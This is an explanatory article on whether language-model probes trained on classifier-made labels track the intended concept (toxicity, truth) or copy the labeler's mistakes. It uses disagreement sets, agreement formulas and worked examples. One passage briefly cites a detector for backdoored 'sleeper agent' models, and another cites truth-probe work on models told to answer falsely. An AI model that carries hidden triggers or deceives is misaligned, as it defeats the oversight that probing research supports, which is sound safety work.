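# Does a probe track the concept or the classifier that labeled its training data? Tests on items where humans and the classifier disagree

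## What does a probe learn from labels made by another model?

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from a language model's internal state as the model processes that text. Researchers build probes for properties such as toxicity, truthfulness and deception. They like probes mostly because they require almost no extra computation, since the model produces its internal state anyway. Training a probe takes labeled examples, and the labels often come from another automatic system (the labeler), such as a toxicity classifier or a large language model with grading instructions. Every labeler makes mistakes, so a probe that matches its labels may have learned either the property the researcher cared about or the labeler's version of it, mistakes included. Researchers can test which it learned by collecting items on which human annotators and the labeler disagree and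 checking whose label the probe matches.

### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a new vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for every token. These vectors are the model's activations, and they carry information about the token and the text before it. Nobody can tell whether the activations contain a given property by looking at the numbers, so researchers use a probe to test for it.

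The commonest kind is linear. Write *h* for the activation vector at some layer. The probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here *w* is a vector of weights, one for each number in *h*, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output *p* serves as the probability that the text has the property. Geometrically, *w* is a direction, and the probe measures how far along it the activation lies. To fit the probe by logistic regression, a researcher chooses the *w* and *b* that minimize the average, over the training examples, of

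−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where *y* is 1 if the example's label is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". The penalty is small when *p* lies near *y* and grows without limit as *p* approaches the wrong end. The label *y* is the only place where toxicity, say, enters the procedure. If *y* is wrong in some regular way, and the activations contain whatever lies behind the regularity, then reproducing the errors lowers the penalty.

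In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained probes on labels from a toxicity classifier. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small open model from Google, respond to toxic comments from Civil Comments, an archive of discussions on news sites. For each response, they recorded the activations at every layer and averaged them over the response's tokens to get one vector per layer. The classifier scored each response between 0 and 1, and responses that scored 0.5 or more were labeled "toxic". Wehner and Fritz fitted one probe per layer, each on 500 labeled samples, and kept the layer that did best on validation data (layer 20). They set the probe's cut-off on 50 held-out samples.

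Held-out items are examples not used to fit the probe. Researchers test on them because a probe with a thousand weights can memorize a few hundred training examples. The usual scores are accuracy, the share of items where the probe's answer matches the label, and AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance). In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend a further check called the control task, which trains the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from the real probe's. This exposes a probe flexible enough to fit anything, but it doesn't protect against a bad labeler, because the labeler's mistakes depend on the text and are not random. Held-out testing doesn't protect against one either when the same labeler supplies both the training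 and test labels, and no person judges a response at any point in Wehner and Fritz's method.

### Why researchers use automatic labels

Probing needs a function that assigns each input its value of the concept. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) call this a "labeling function" in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* and warn that getting one may take substantial human effort for a single concept. Labeling toxicity is also unpleasant. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) note in *Lost in Moderation* that human moderation is expensive and hard to scale, and that it exposes outsourced workers, some paid as little as $1.80 an hour, to distressing material.

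Sometimes researchers use a classifier because they have too much text to label by hand. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) had at least 80 gigabytes of web text to score for *RealToxicityPrompts*, so they used Perspective API, Google's toxicity-scoring service. When they checked it by hand, their judgments agreed with Perspective's on 88% of 100 sampled web documents and 80% of 100 texts written by a language model. The lower figure is more relevant to a probe that reads a model's own responses.

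Some probes are trained on labels from another model. Wehner and Fritz took their toxicity labels from a classifier built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to mark which names, dates and citations in a long answer lacked support. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to label conversations as high-stakes or low-stakes for both training and evaluation, and acknowledges that its probes "may simply learn to replicate" GPT-4o's interpretation.

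Perspective shuts down at the end of 2026, and language models, which make errors of their own, are taking over its work. Yue and Vance (2026) found in *"You" Is Not Toxic* that Claude Haiku 5.5 flags 51% of harmless news comments that contain four or more second-person words, compared with 12% of those that contain none.

### The concept, the human label and the labeler's verdict

The word "toxic" can easily refer to several things at once. The concept is the property the researcher wants to detect, defined in writing before anyone labels anything. Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, the Alphabet unit behind Perspective, defined a toxic comment in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017) as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive a reader out of the discussion. The labeler's verdict is the automatic system's output, often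 a score that the researcher converts to a label using a threshold.

A human label is the judgment of one or more annotators. It is evidence about the concept, but it can be wrong because people misread, get tired and disagree with each other. Yue and Vance measured this by comparing one randomly chosen crowd rater per comment with the majority of the other raters. Among comments the majority judged non-toxic, the single rater flagged 6% of those without the word "you" and 10% of those that used it four or more times.

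A probe trained on a classifier's labels can also learn from human judgment indirectly, because the classifier may itself have been trained on human ratings. This is true of Detoxify, the toolkit that Wehner and Fritz cite for their classifier. According to the model card for Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, the toxicity labels in its training data combine the ratings of up to ten annotators. When a new human label conflicts with the label from such a classifier, the model's prediction of how people would rate the comment differs from how people did rate it.

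With a probe, a labeler and a concept there are three agreements to keep apart:

- Probe–labeler agreement is the share of items on which the probe gives the labeler's label.
- Probe–concept agreement is the share of items on which the probe gives the correct label for the concept.
- Labeler–concept agreement is the share of items on which the labeler gives the correct label for the concept.

Researchers can compute probe–labeler agreement automatically on as many items as they like. Probe–concept and labeler–concept agreement require someone to decide the correct label, and in practice researchers estimate them from human labels. Users of a probe want to know its probe–concept agreement, but a held-out test with automatic labels measures probe–labeler agreement. The two can differ by as much as the share of items the labeler gets wrong.

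### One comment, two probes

Vasserman's *Conversation—AI*, a Jigsaw slide deck, uses the sentence "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" as an example of what a naively trained toxicity classifier gets wrong. The classifier gave it a toxicity score of 0.82, but the comment is harmless by Jigsaw's own definition, since it is hard to imagine anyone leaving a discussion over it. Dixon and colleagues traced such errors to the training data, in which "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, so the classifier came to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

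Suppose a researcher labels the data with this classifier, using a cutoff of 0.5. The festival comment gets the label "toxic" and goes into the held-out test set, where the researcher tests two probes. The first uses a direction in the activations that corresponds to rudeness and hostility. It gives the comment a low score, perhaps 0.1, which counts as wrong. The second uses a direction that mixes hostility with the mention of gay people, which is roughly what the classifier responds to. It gives the comment 0.8, which counts as correct. If the test used a human label of "not toxic" instead, the first probe would be correct and the second would be wrong.

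The two probes would be indistinguishable on most comments. Both should give a high score to "Shut up. You're an idiot!", which scores 0.9 in the same slides, and they would perform about equally well on a test set full of open insults and plain small talk.

The threshold can give opposite labels to sentences with similar scores. The slides also list "Being transgender is independent of sexual orientation" at 0.52 and "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam" at 0.46. Neither is rude, yet a cutoff of 0.5 labels the first toxic and the second harmless. The probe trains on only the 1 and the 0, which don't show how close the scores were to the cutoff.

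The comments that separate the two probes depend on the labeler. Unitary built Detoxify's RoBERTa model to reduce bias against mentions of identity, so it may well not flag the festival comment. But a single word can still change Detoxify's score sharply. In Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?*, "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scores 99.70% with "stupid" and 0.05% without it. To separate the probes, a researcher using Detoxify would want comments like this one.

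A single comment, even a well-chosen one, proves little. A probe might flag the festival announcement because of a crude cue that it did not learn from the labeler. McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" and changed its answer when they deleted "emergency", but this does not show whether GPT-4o would have made the same mistake. A probe that misses most toxicity would also leave the festival comment unflagged, so a correct answer there does not show that the probe learned the concept. The test therefore needs a disagreement set, a collection of items on which the human label and the labeler's label differ.

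### Reading a property and using it

High probe accuracy shows that a property is decodable, meaning that a classifier can recover it from the activations. Whether the language model uses that information is a separate question. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation can carry information that is "leftover" from earlier processing and that later layers never use. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that researchers should use probes only to suggest hypotheses about what the model does, and then test those hypotheses by intervening on the model.

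Amnesic probing is one such intervention. The experimenter removes from the activation its component along the probe's direction,

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

lets the model continue from h̃, and watches whether its behavior changes. If the model does markedly worse at some task, that is evidence that the task depended on the removed information, provided the removal did not damage other concepts along the way. If nothing changes, the result is harder to read, because the model may hold the same information in another form.

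*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found that much of what one truth probe read had little effect on the model's answers. The researchers instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly to factual statements. With a sparse autoencoder, a tool that approximates an activation vector as a sum of simpler features, they ranked 16,384 features by how closely each lines up with the probe's weights and, separately, by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" is to it. Only 12 features made the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped 13% to 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high for the probe alone flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The probe's own output shifted far more when they removed the probe-only features.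 The contrast in flipped answers weakens to 12% against 8.5% when the features are chosen on half of the statements and removed on the other half, and the result comes from a single model and task.

Whether a probe tracks the concept is a separate question from whether the model uses the information the probe reads. A probe may track toxicity accurately in a model that never uses that information, and it may copy a labeler's mistakes in a model that relies heavily on the features the probe reads. For a filter that only has to flag bad cases, only the accuracy of the flags matters. Barez and colleagues give the example of a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models with a hidden behavior that a trigger sets off. It reached an AUROC above 99% without any account of the mechanism. But the experimenters could know the right answer for every test item without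 asking a labeler, because the trigger is either in the prompt or it isn't, and this is rarely possible for toxicity or truth.

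## Why can't an ordinary test score tell the labeler from the concept?

A probe that has learned the concept and one that has learned to reproduce the classifier's labels give different answers only on items the classifier labeled wrong. A decent classifier mislabels few items, so an ordinary held-out score depends mostly on items where the two probes agree.

### Splitting the score

Suppose there are only two labels, such as toxic and not toxic, and assume for now that the human label is always correct, although annotators do make mistakes. Three quantities then fix both agreement figures:

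- *q* is the share of all items on which the labeler and the concept differ. These disputed items form the disagreement set.
- *a* is the share of the remaining items on which the probe gives the label that the labeler and the concept have in common.
- *s*, the siding rate, is the share of the disagreement set on which the probe gives the human label. (The name is not a standard one.)

Where the labeler is right, a probe that matches the labeler also matches the concept, so these items add (1 − q)a to both figures. On a disputed item, one of the two possible labels is the human's and the other is the labeler's. The probe has to give one of them, so it matches the human label on a share *s* of the set and the labeler's on the remaining 1 − s. Adding up:

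probe–concept agreement = (1 − q)a + qs

probe–labeler agreement = (1 − q)a + q(1 − s)

A probe's accuracy against human labels minus its accuracy against the classifier's labels is q(2s − 1), where q is the share of items on which the humans and the classifier disagree, and s is the share of those items on which the probe matches the humans. The probe's accuracy on the remaining items, *a*, contributes equally to both scores and cancels. The difference ranges from −q for a probe that repeats all of the classifier's mistakes to +q for a probe that repeats none. If the classifier is wrong on 5% of items, the two scores differ by at most five percentage points.

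Five points can still matter a great deal, as four imaginary probes show for q = 0.05:

| Probe | a | s | Probe–labeler agreement | Probe–concept agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.10 | 95.7% | 91.7% |
| B | 0.986 | 0.60 | 95.7% | 96.7% |
| Exact copy of the labeler | 1 | 0 | 100% | 95% |
| Always right about the concept | 1 | 1 | 95% | 100% |

On 10,000 test items, the labeler makes 500 mistakes. Probe A repeats 450 of them and probe B repeats 200. On the other 9,500 items, where the labeler is right, A is wrong 380 times and B is wrong 133 times. Both probes therefore match the labeler about 9,570 times, but A is wrong about the concept 830 times and B only 333 times.

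The flawless probe scores lowest of the four on the ordinary test, because the test counts an error whenever the probe corrects the labeler. A researcher who keeps whichever layer does best on validation data, as Wehner and Fritz did, may therefore pick the layer that best copies the labeler. The score alone also gives only a rough idea of how often a probe matches the concept. With q = 0.05, a probe that agrees with the labeler on 95.7% of items could agree with the concept on anywhere from 90.7% to 99.3% of them.

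A very high score can even be a bad sign. Suppose a probe matches the labeler on 99% of items and the labeler is wrong on 5%. Even if the 1% of items where they differ are all labeler mistakes, *s* is at most 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, so the probe repeats at least 80% of the labeler's mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) applies the same reasoning to large language models fine-tuned on labels from smaller ones. The large models' agreement with their supervisors was often noticeably higher than the supervisors' own accuracy, which can happen only if the large models repeat some of the mistakes. The paper also plots agreement separately for items the supervisor gets right and items it gets wrong, which with two labels are *a* and 1 − *s*.

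The ordinary score can also be too low. McHugh, Snyder and Yager (2019), in *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations*, simulated a medical test on 200 patients and then randomly made 5% of the reference diagnoses wrong. The test's apparent AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.940, although the test had not changed. Random errors in the reference don't affect the test's results, so the test is still right about most of the misdiagnosed patients, and each of those correct results counts against it. McHugh and colleagues also note that a test can look better than it is when it shares a bias with the reference and misclassifies the same patients. They consider this rare in medicine, but it is a more serious worry for probes, because probes are trained to match the reference.

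### What a full test set can hide

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports a case in which two sets of labels give a classifier nearly the same score. The classifier, Laya, was trained on labels from a language model, and the labels on its 1,065 held-out items came from the same source. A model from a different family then relabeled those items and gave the same answer on 96.5% of them. Laya's accuracy was up to 1.5 points lower against the new labels than against the original ones on six of the seven test sets, and equal on the seventh. This pattern is consistent with Laya having partly copied its labeler, but the two sets of labels differed on only 37 items, and no person had judged them.

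The effect on comparisons between classifiers can be much larger. For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), crowd workers reviewed pictures from ImageNet, a standard image collection, that an algorithm had flagged as probably mislabeled. For 1,428 of them, most of the workers preferred the algorithm's proposed label. These pictures were 2.9% of those with a settled label, and correcting them barely changed how 34 image classifiers ranked on the whole set. On the mislabeled pictures alone, the corrections nearly reversed the ranking. NASNet-large fell from first under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, while ResNet-18 rose from last to first. One explanation in the paper is that the stronger networks had learned patterns in the labeling errors.

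The selection of pictures may explain part of the reversal. The algorithm used the predictions of ResNet-50, one of the ranked networks, and a picture entered the set only if workers preferred the algorithm's proposed label. This favors ResNet-50, which rose from 20th to 2nd, and probably also the smaller ResNet-18.

Correct test labels do not solve the problem if too few test items separate the concept from the things that usually appear with it. Most horse pictures show pastures, for example, so a probe that detects pastures gets most pictures right. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained an ordinary probe to detect a concept, such as horses, from the activations of an image classifier. They then trained a second probe, using the first probe's false positives as its positive examples. Averaged over 148 concepts, the ordinary probes scored 81% on held-out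 pictures, and the second probes scored 74% even though none of their positive examples contained the concept.

### AUROC on the disagreement set

The siding rate depends on the probe's cutoff, and AUROC does not, so it is useful to compute both. With two labels, every disputed item that is positive by the human label is negative by the labeler's, and the other way round. The two sets of labels are complements. AUROC compares every positive item with every negative one, counting a tie as one half. Switching to the labeler's labels swaps the two roles in every pair, so

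AUROC against the labeler = 1 − AUROC against the human labels,

an identity that Jayabahu (2026) states in *The Truth Was Never Gone*.

In an example with four disputed comments, annotators find two toxic, which the probe scores 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless, which it scores 0.55 and 0.2. The toxic comment scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a toxic and a harmless comment, so the AUROC is 0.75 against the human labels and therefore 0.25 against the labeler's. With a cutoff of 0.5, however, the probe matches the human label only for the comments at 0.7 and 0.2, so *s* is 0.5 and doesn't show that the ranking favors the human labels. With a cutoff of 0.3, *s* would be 0.75.

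Reporting both AUROCs adds no evidence because they carry the same information. A value of 0.25 against the human labels means that the probe tends to rank the disputed items in the labeler's order. A probe that had learned nothing about either label would score 0.5.

The identity fails on a full test set, where the undisputed items can raise both AUROCs. If 5% of the positives and 5% of the negatives are disputed, about 90% of the positive-negative pairs contain no disputed item. AUROC on the full set is therefore no better than accuracy at exposing a probe that copies the classifier.

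### False positives and false negatives

Some disputed items are the labeler's false positives, such as a harmless comment labeled toxic. Others are its false negatives, such as a veiled insult labeled harmless. To match the human labels, a probe must flag only the false negatives. A probe that flags very little will do well on the false positives and badly on the false negatives, whatever it has learned.

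Write s_FP and s_FN for the siding rates on the two kinds of mistake, and *f* for the share of the set that is false positives. Then

s = f·s_FP + (1 − f)·s_FN.

A cautious probe might have s_FP = 0.9 and s_FN = 0.2. If 80% of the disagreement set is false positives, the probe's overall siding rate is 0.76, and it seems to follow the annotators. If only 20% of the set is false positives, the rate is 0.34, and the same probe seems to follow the labeler. The mix depends on the labeler and on how the researcher collected the items. A labeler that overreacts to second-person words, as Claude Haiku 5.5 does, would produce many false positives. A swear-word filter would miss politely worded abuse and so produce false negatives.

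The sum s_FP + s_FN is a simple check of whether a probe leans toward the human labels or the labeler's. The sum is 1 for a probe that never flags anything (1 + 0) or flags everything (0 + 1), and about 1 for a probe that flags at random, whatever its flagging rate. A sum above 1 means that the probe flags a larger share of the disputed comments that people find toxic than of those they find harmless, while a sum below 1 means that it leans toward the labeler. The cautious probe's sum of 1.1 shows a slight lean toward the human labels, which isn't clear from 0.76 or 0.34 alone. If the labeler errs in only one direction, neither this sum nor AUROC can be computed, and a high siding rate may be due only to the cutoff.

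Medical regulators face a similar problem when a manufacturer compares a new test with an established but fallible one. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends publishing the full two-by-two table and reporting agreement separately for positives and negatives, because a single overall figure can mislead. It also warns that two tests "could agree and both be wrong". For a probe, the useful table has four cells, one for each combination of human label and labeler's label. Each cell gives the number of items and the share the probe flagged. Readers can calculate *a*, s_FP and s_FN from these eight numbers, and also *q* if the items are a random sample.

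### A siding rate near one half

A siding rate of 0.05 or 0.95 is fairly easy to interpret, but a rate near 0.5 can have several causes. For example, the probe may have learned only some of the labeler's mistakes. If it follows the labeler on comments that mention gay people (siding rate 0.1) but not on friendly swearing (0.9), and the set contains equal numbers of each, the average is 0.5. That average alone would suggest that the probe leans neither way, but splitting the set by type of mistake would reveal the difference.

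The items may also be hard for the probe. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of their test pictures with random ones, and the accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 0.83 to 0.55, where guessing gives 0.5. The probes had relied on the original backgrounds and had little else to use, so their accuracy fell even though no labeler had biased them toward wrong answers. The pasted backgrounds may also have made the pictures odd in other ways.

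Noise has the same effect. If annotators are close to guessing on the disputed items, *s* moves toward one half whatever the probe does. In a small set, *s* can also be near one half by chance.

### Comparing with equally hard items

Disputed items tend to be harder than average. In the tests of Laya, the second labeler's disagreements fell where Laya itself made errors, and they tended toward the label most easily confused with the original. Comparing a probe's siding rate with its accuracy on all undisputed items is therefore misleading, because most of those items are easy. Probe B matches the human label on 98.6% of undisputed items and 60% of disputed ones, but that drop may be due partly to copying the classifier and partly to the difficulty of the disputed items.

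General measures of shared error do not separate the two. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two models with 90% accuracy agree on at least 81% of items even if their errors are independent. An existing measure called error consistency corrects for this:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected from their accuracies alone. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for completely shared ones. Between the labeler and the imaginary probes above, *k* is 0.66 for A and 0.46 for B. So the measure does rank A as the closer copy, but B's 0.46 is hard to interpret. Two classifiers that learned separately would also share errors on comments that are hard for everyone.

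A better comparison uses agreement items that are as hard as the disputed ones. For each disputed comment, the researcher finds a similar comment on which the human label and the labeler's label agree. The two comments should be similar in topic, length, how far the labeler's score is from the cutoff, and how divided the annotators were. The researcher should not use the probe's confidence to choose matches, since the comparison is meant to test the probe. The probe's accuracy on these matched items is a_m.

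If a_m is 0.62 for probe B, its siding rate of 0.60 is about what the difficulty of the items would predict, and there is no sign that it copies the labeler. If a_m is 0.95, difficulty cannot explain the drop, and copying becomes the likely cause. We can roughly estimate the extent of copying by assuming that the probe copies the labeler on a share *c* of the disputed items and is as accurate on the rest as on the matched items. Then s = (1 − c)a_m, which gives c = 0.37 for a_m = 0.95. If a_m and *s* are both near 0.5, the probe cannot handle this sort of item, and the test reveals little about what it tracks.

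The match covers only the features the researcher thought of. Drawing both kinds of item from the same source can improve it. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) studies cases where a model rejects its own right answer or endorses its own wrong one. One of its analyses adds back the answers that the model judged correctly and compares answers to the same question, so that a question's difficulty cannot affect only one kind of case.

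### Three or more labels

Many labelers choose among more than two labels. A fact-checking pipeline might sort claims into "supported", "contradicted" and "not enough evidence". If the human label is "contradicted" and the pipeline's is "supported", the probe can answer "not enough evidence" and match neither. Let *t* be the share of the disagreement set on which the probe gives the labeler's label. Then

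probe–concept agreement = (1 − q)a + qs

probe–labeler agreement = (1 − q)a + qt

The gap is *q*(*s* − *t*), and its size still cannot exceed *q*. But *s* no longer determines *t*, so a report has to give both. The AUROC identity still holds for one label at a time. For "supported", it holds on the disputed claims that either the annotator or the pipeline, but not both, labeled "supported".

Leaving out the answers that match neither label has caused problems in computer vision research. In the cue-conflict benchmark, each picture combines the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a bear with the texture of a clock. The standard score is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, note that a model that names the shape on 8% of pictures and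 the texture on 2% gets the same score as one that names the shape on 80% and the texture on 20%. The first model names neither object on the other 90% of pictures, and the score leaves those out.

A test score is even harder to interpret when the model must choose from a short list of labels. On the benchmark's pictures, image classifiers named the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time when they could use all their labels. When Kim and colleagues restricted the choice, those figures rose to 20% and 30%. Among answers that matched either cue, the share naming the shape rose from about a sixth to two fifths, although the models hadn't changed. A probe should therefore be tested with all the labels it will choose from in actual use, even on items where only two are in dispute.

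The two cues may also differ in strength. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) observes that the texture covers the whole picture, which strengthens its signal relative to the shape's. The paper also notes that the texture carries color and bits of outline. A preference for texture on such pictures therefore partly reflects how they were made. The same could happen with comments in which the word that misleads the labeler appears five times and the sign of actual hostility appears once.

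When there are more than two labels, it also matters which wrong answer the probe gives. Goel and colleagues criticize error consistency because it counts two models as agreeing when they are wrong in different ways. A wrong answer may be a sign of copying only if it matches the labeler's wrong label, and even then the match can be a coincidence, because some labels are easy to mix up. Suppose the pipeline labels a set of contradicted claims correctly, and the probe calls 20% of them "not enough evidence." On matched claims that the pipeline mislabeled "not enough evidence," the probe would give that same answer about 20% of the time even if it had learned nothing from the pipeline's errors. Only a *t* well above 0.20 would point to copying.

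## When does a probe copy the labeler's mistakes?

A probe learns the labeler's mistakes only if it can predict them from the activations. Other mistakes act as noise and mostly average out over many examples, so two labelers with the same accuracy can produce very different probes.

### Ten thousand comments

Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 comments are toxic. Another 1,000 are harmless but name an identity group, such as gay people or Muslims. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that no toxic comment names such a group. The labeler wrongly flags 600 of the harmless comments that name a group, an error that real toxicity classifiers have made. It labels everything else correctly, so its accuracy is 94%.

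Suppose also that a linear probe can read both toxicity and the mention of a group from the activations, but that nothing in the activations separates the 600 flagged group comments from the other 400. The probe must then treat all 1,000 alike. Flagging them all contradicts the labeler on 400 comments, compared with 600 for flagging none, so the probe that best predicts the labels flags all 1,000. It agrees with the labeler on 96% of comments and with the concept on 90%. Its siding rate *s* is 0 because it repeats all 600 of the labeler's mistakes. It is also less accurate than the labeler, because it wrongly flags all 1,000 group comments and the labeler wrongly flags only 600.

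A probe that tracks the concept flags all the toxic comments and no others, so it agrees with the concept on 100% of comments and has an *s* of 1. But it agrees with the labeler on only 94%, so it scores two points lower than the other probe on the ordinary held-out test, which uses the labeler's labels.

If the same 600 errors are instead scattered at random over the 9,000 harmless comments, only about 67 of the group comments have the wrong label, and flagging all 1,000 would lower agreement with the labeler to about 85%. The concept-tracking probe still agrees with the labeler on 94% of comments, so it becomes the best predictor of the labels, even though the labeler is as accurate as before.

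The table adds two variants:

| The labeler's errors | What the best predictor of the labels flags | Probe–labeler agreement | Probe–concept agreement | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 of the 1,000 group comments, with nothing to tell them apart | Toxic comments and all group comments | 96% | 90% | 0 |
| The same 600, readable from the activations | Toxic comments and those 600 | 100% | 94% | 0 |
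| 400 of the 1,000 group comments, with nothing to tell them apart | Toxic comments | 96% | 100% | 1 |
| 600 at random among the 9,000 harmless comments | Toxic comments | 94% | 100% | 1 |

The second row could arise if the labeler reacted to "gay" but not to "Muslim", since activations almost certainly distinguish the two words. In the third row, the labeler's error is systematic, but the probe still classifies every comment correctly because most group comments have the right label. The error still raises the probe's scores to about 0.4 for these comments, compared with about 0 for other harmless comments, if the probe is well fitted. A researcher who lowers the cutoff to 0.3 to catch more toxicity will therefore flag all 1,000.

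The cutoff also matters in the first row, where the probe scores group comments at about 0.6 and toxic ones at nearly 1. A cutoff of 0.8 would make every verdict correct, so the probe's AUROC against the correct labels is 1 on the full set, even though *s* is 0 at the usual cutoff. If the labeler had flagged all 1,000 group comments, training on its labels would not teach the probe to score them below the toxic ones.

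### Why random errors cancel

Let η(x) be the probability that a comment with activations x is toxic, and let the labeler flip each correct label with probability ρ. The probability that the comment gets the label "toxic" is then

η̃(x) = (1 − ρ)η(x) + ρ(1 − η(x)) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)η(x).

If ρ is below one half, η̃(x) exceeds one half exactly when η(x) does. With ρ = 0.3, for example, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.66 and 0.1 becomes 0.34. The flips move probabilities toward one half but never across it, so the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the correct ones.

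Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan proved in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) that this still holds when the flip rate varies between inputs, as long as the rate is below one half for every input and the same for both true labels. They also showed that the guarantee applies only to a cutoff of 0.5.

Errors that go mostly one way can do damage at much lower rates. If the labeler flips harmless comments with probability ρ₀ and toxic ones with probability ρ₁, then

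η̃(x) = (1 − ρ₁)η(x) + ρ₀(1 − η(x)).

For a comment that is certainly harmless, η̃ equals ρ₀, and the threshold is again one half. But suppose the activations give a comment a 0.4 probability of being toxic (η = 0.4), and the labeler flags 20% of such comments when they are harmless and all of them when they are toxic. Then η̃ = 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52, so the best predictor of the labels flags the comment, though it is more likely harmless than toxic. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) derives a general condition that is likewise strictest where η is close to one half.

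These theorems describe the best classifier of any form, which a particular method may not find. In a simulation by Cannings and colleagues, 90% of items belonged to one class and 30% of the training labels were flipped at random. Two flexible methods, nearest neighbors and support vector machines, performed well given enough data. Linear discriminant analysis, which models each class as a bell-shaped cloud, never reached the best achievable accuracy, however much data it had. In that model, the flips shift the linear classifier's cutoff but not its direction, so a small set of correct labels could fix the cutoff.

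The worst case is more serious for logistic regression, the usual way to fit a probe. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) summarizes a theorem by Long and Servedio. They constructed data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, but on which logistic regression and similar methods do no better than guessing when labels are randomly flipped at any rate. van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson proved in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) that strong L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights, makes most standard methods robust to such flips. We can't infer from Long and Servedio's theorem how often real activations resemble the data they constructed.

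### Which errors a linear probe inherits

A labeler's errors are rarely all random or all systematic. For a linear probe fitted by squared error, Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact way to divide them. Write the labeler's output as the truth plus an error *e*. Let *Pe* be the part of the error that the probe can express as a linear function of the activations, and *Qe* the rest. With unlimited data,

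labeler's error = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖²

probe's error = A + ‖Pe‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the average square and *A* is the error of a probe trained on correct labels. The probe inherits *Pe* in full and filters out *Qe*, so it beats its labeler whenever ‖Qe‖² is larger than *A*.

In the 10,000-comment example, *A* is 0 and the labeler's squared error is 0.06 in both versions. When the 600 errors fall on group comments, the probe inherits 0.036 of that 0.06, because it can express the rule "add 0.6 if the comment names a group". When the errors are scattered, the probe inherits only 0.004, because it scores all harmless comments slightly higher.

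Real probes train on limited data, usually with a penalty on large weights, so the errors they copy also depend on how strongly the activations vary in each direction. In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman found that linear classifiers trained on fixed representations repeat the labeler's errors that line up with the principal representations, roughly the directions in which the activations vary most consistently. A measure based on this analysis predicted trends in how well 52 language models learned from weaker ones, without using any correct labels. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reports a similar result for linear regression, where the student copies the teacher's error one-for-one in the directions it has learned and suppresses it in the others.

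It is not always possible to tell from unlabeled text whether a probe has improved on its labeler. Li and Cai construct two hypothetical cases with identical inputs, labelers and trained students. The student's squared error is 1 higher than the labeler's in one case and 3 lower in the other, so telling the cases apart requires correct labels.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained larger "student" models on labels from small "supervisor" models. Larger students repeated their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to fit them. The researchers suggest that the errors of smaller models may be hard for pretrained models to fit, at least with limited data.

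Copying also increased during training. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on correct labels often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. The study measures how much of the gap the student closes between the supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy the student would reach if trained on correct labels. On language tasks, choosing the stopping point by accuracy on correct labels closed 10 percentage points more of this gap than choosing it by agreement with the supervisor, and 15 points more than training to the end.

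In one of the experiments, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labeled 40,000 pictures with 56.6% accuracy. Linear probes trained on those labels, using activations from two newer image models, reached 60.7% and 64.2%. Both were more accurate than AlexNet, but probes trained on the same activations with correct labels reached 63.7% and 74.9%.

In another experiment, the researchers made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's verdict to every prompt. The average share of the gap that the student closed fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. Something similar could happen to a probe if the text contains an obvious cue to the labeler's verdict.

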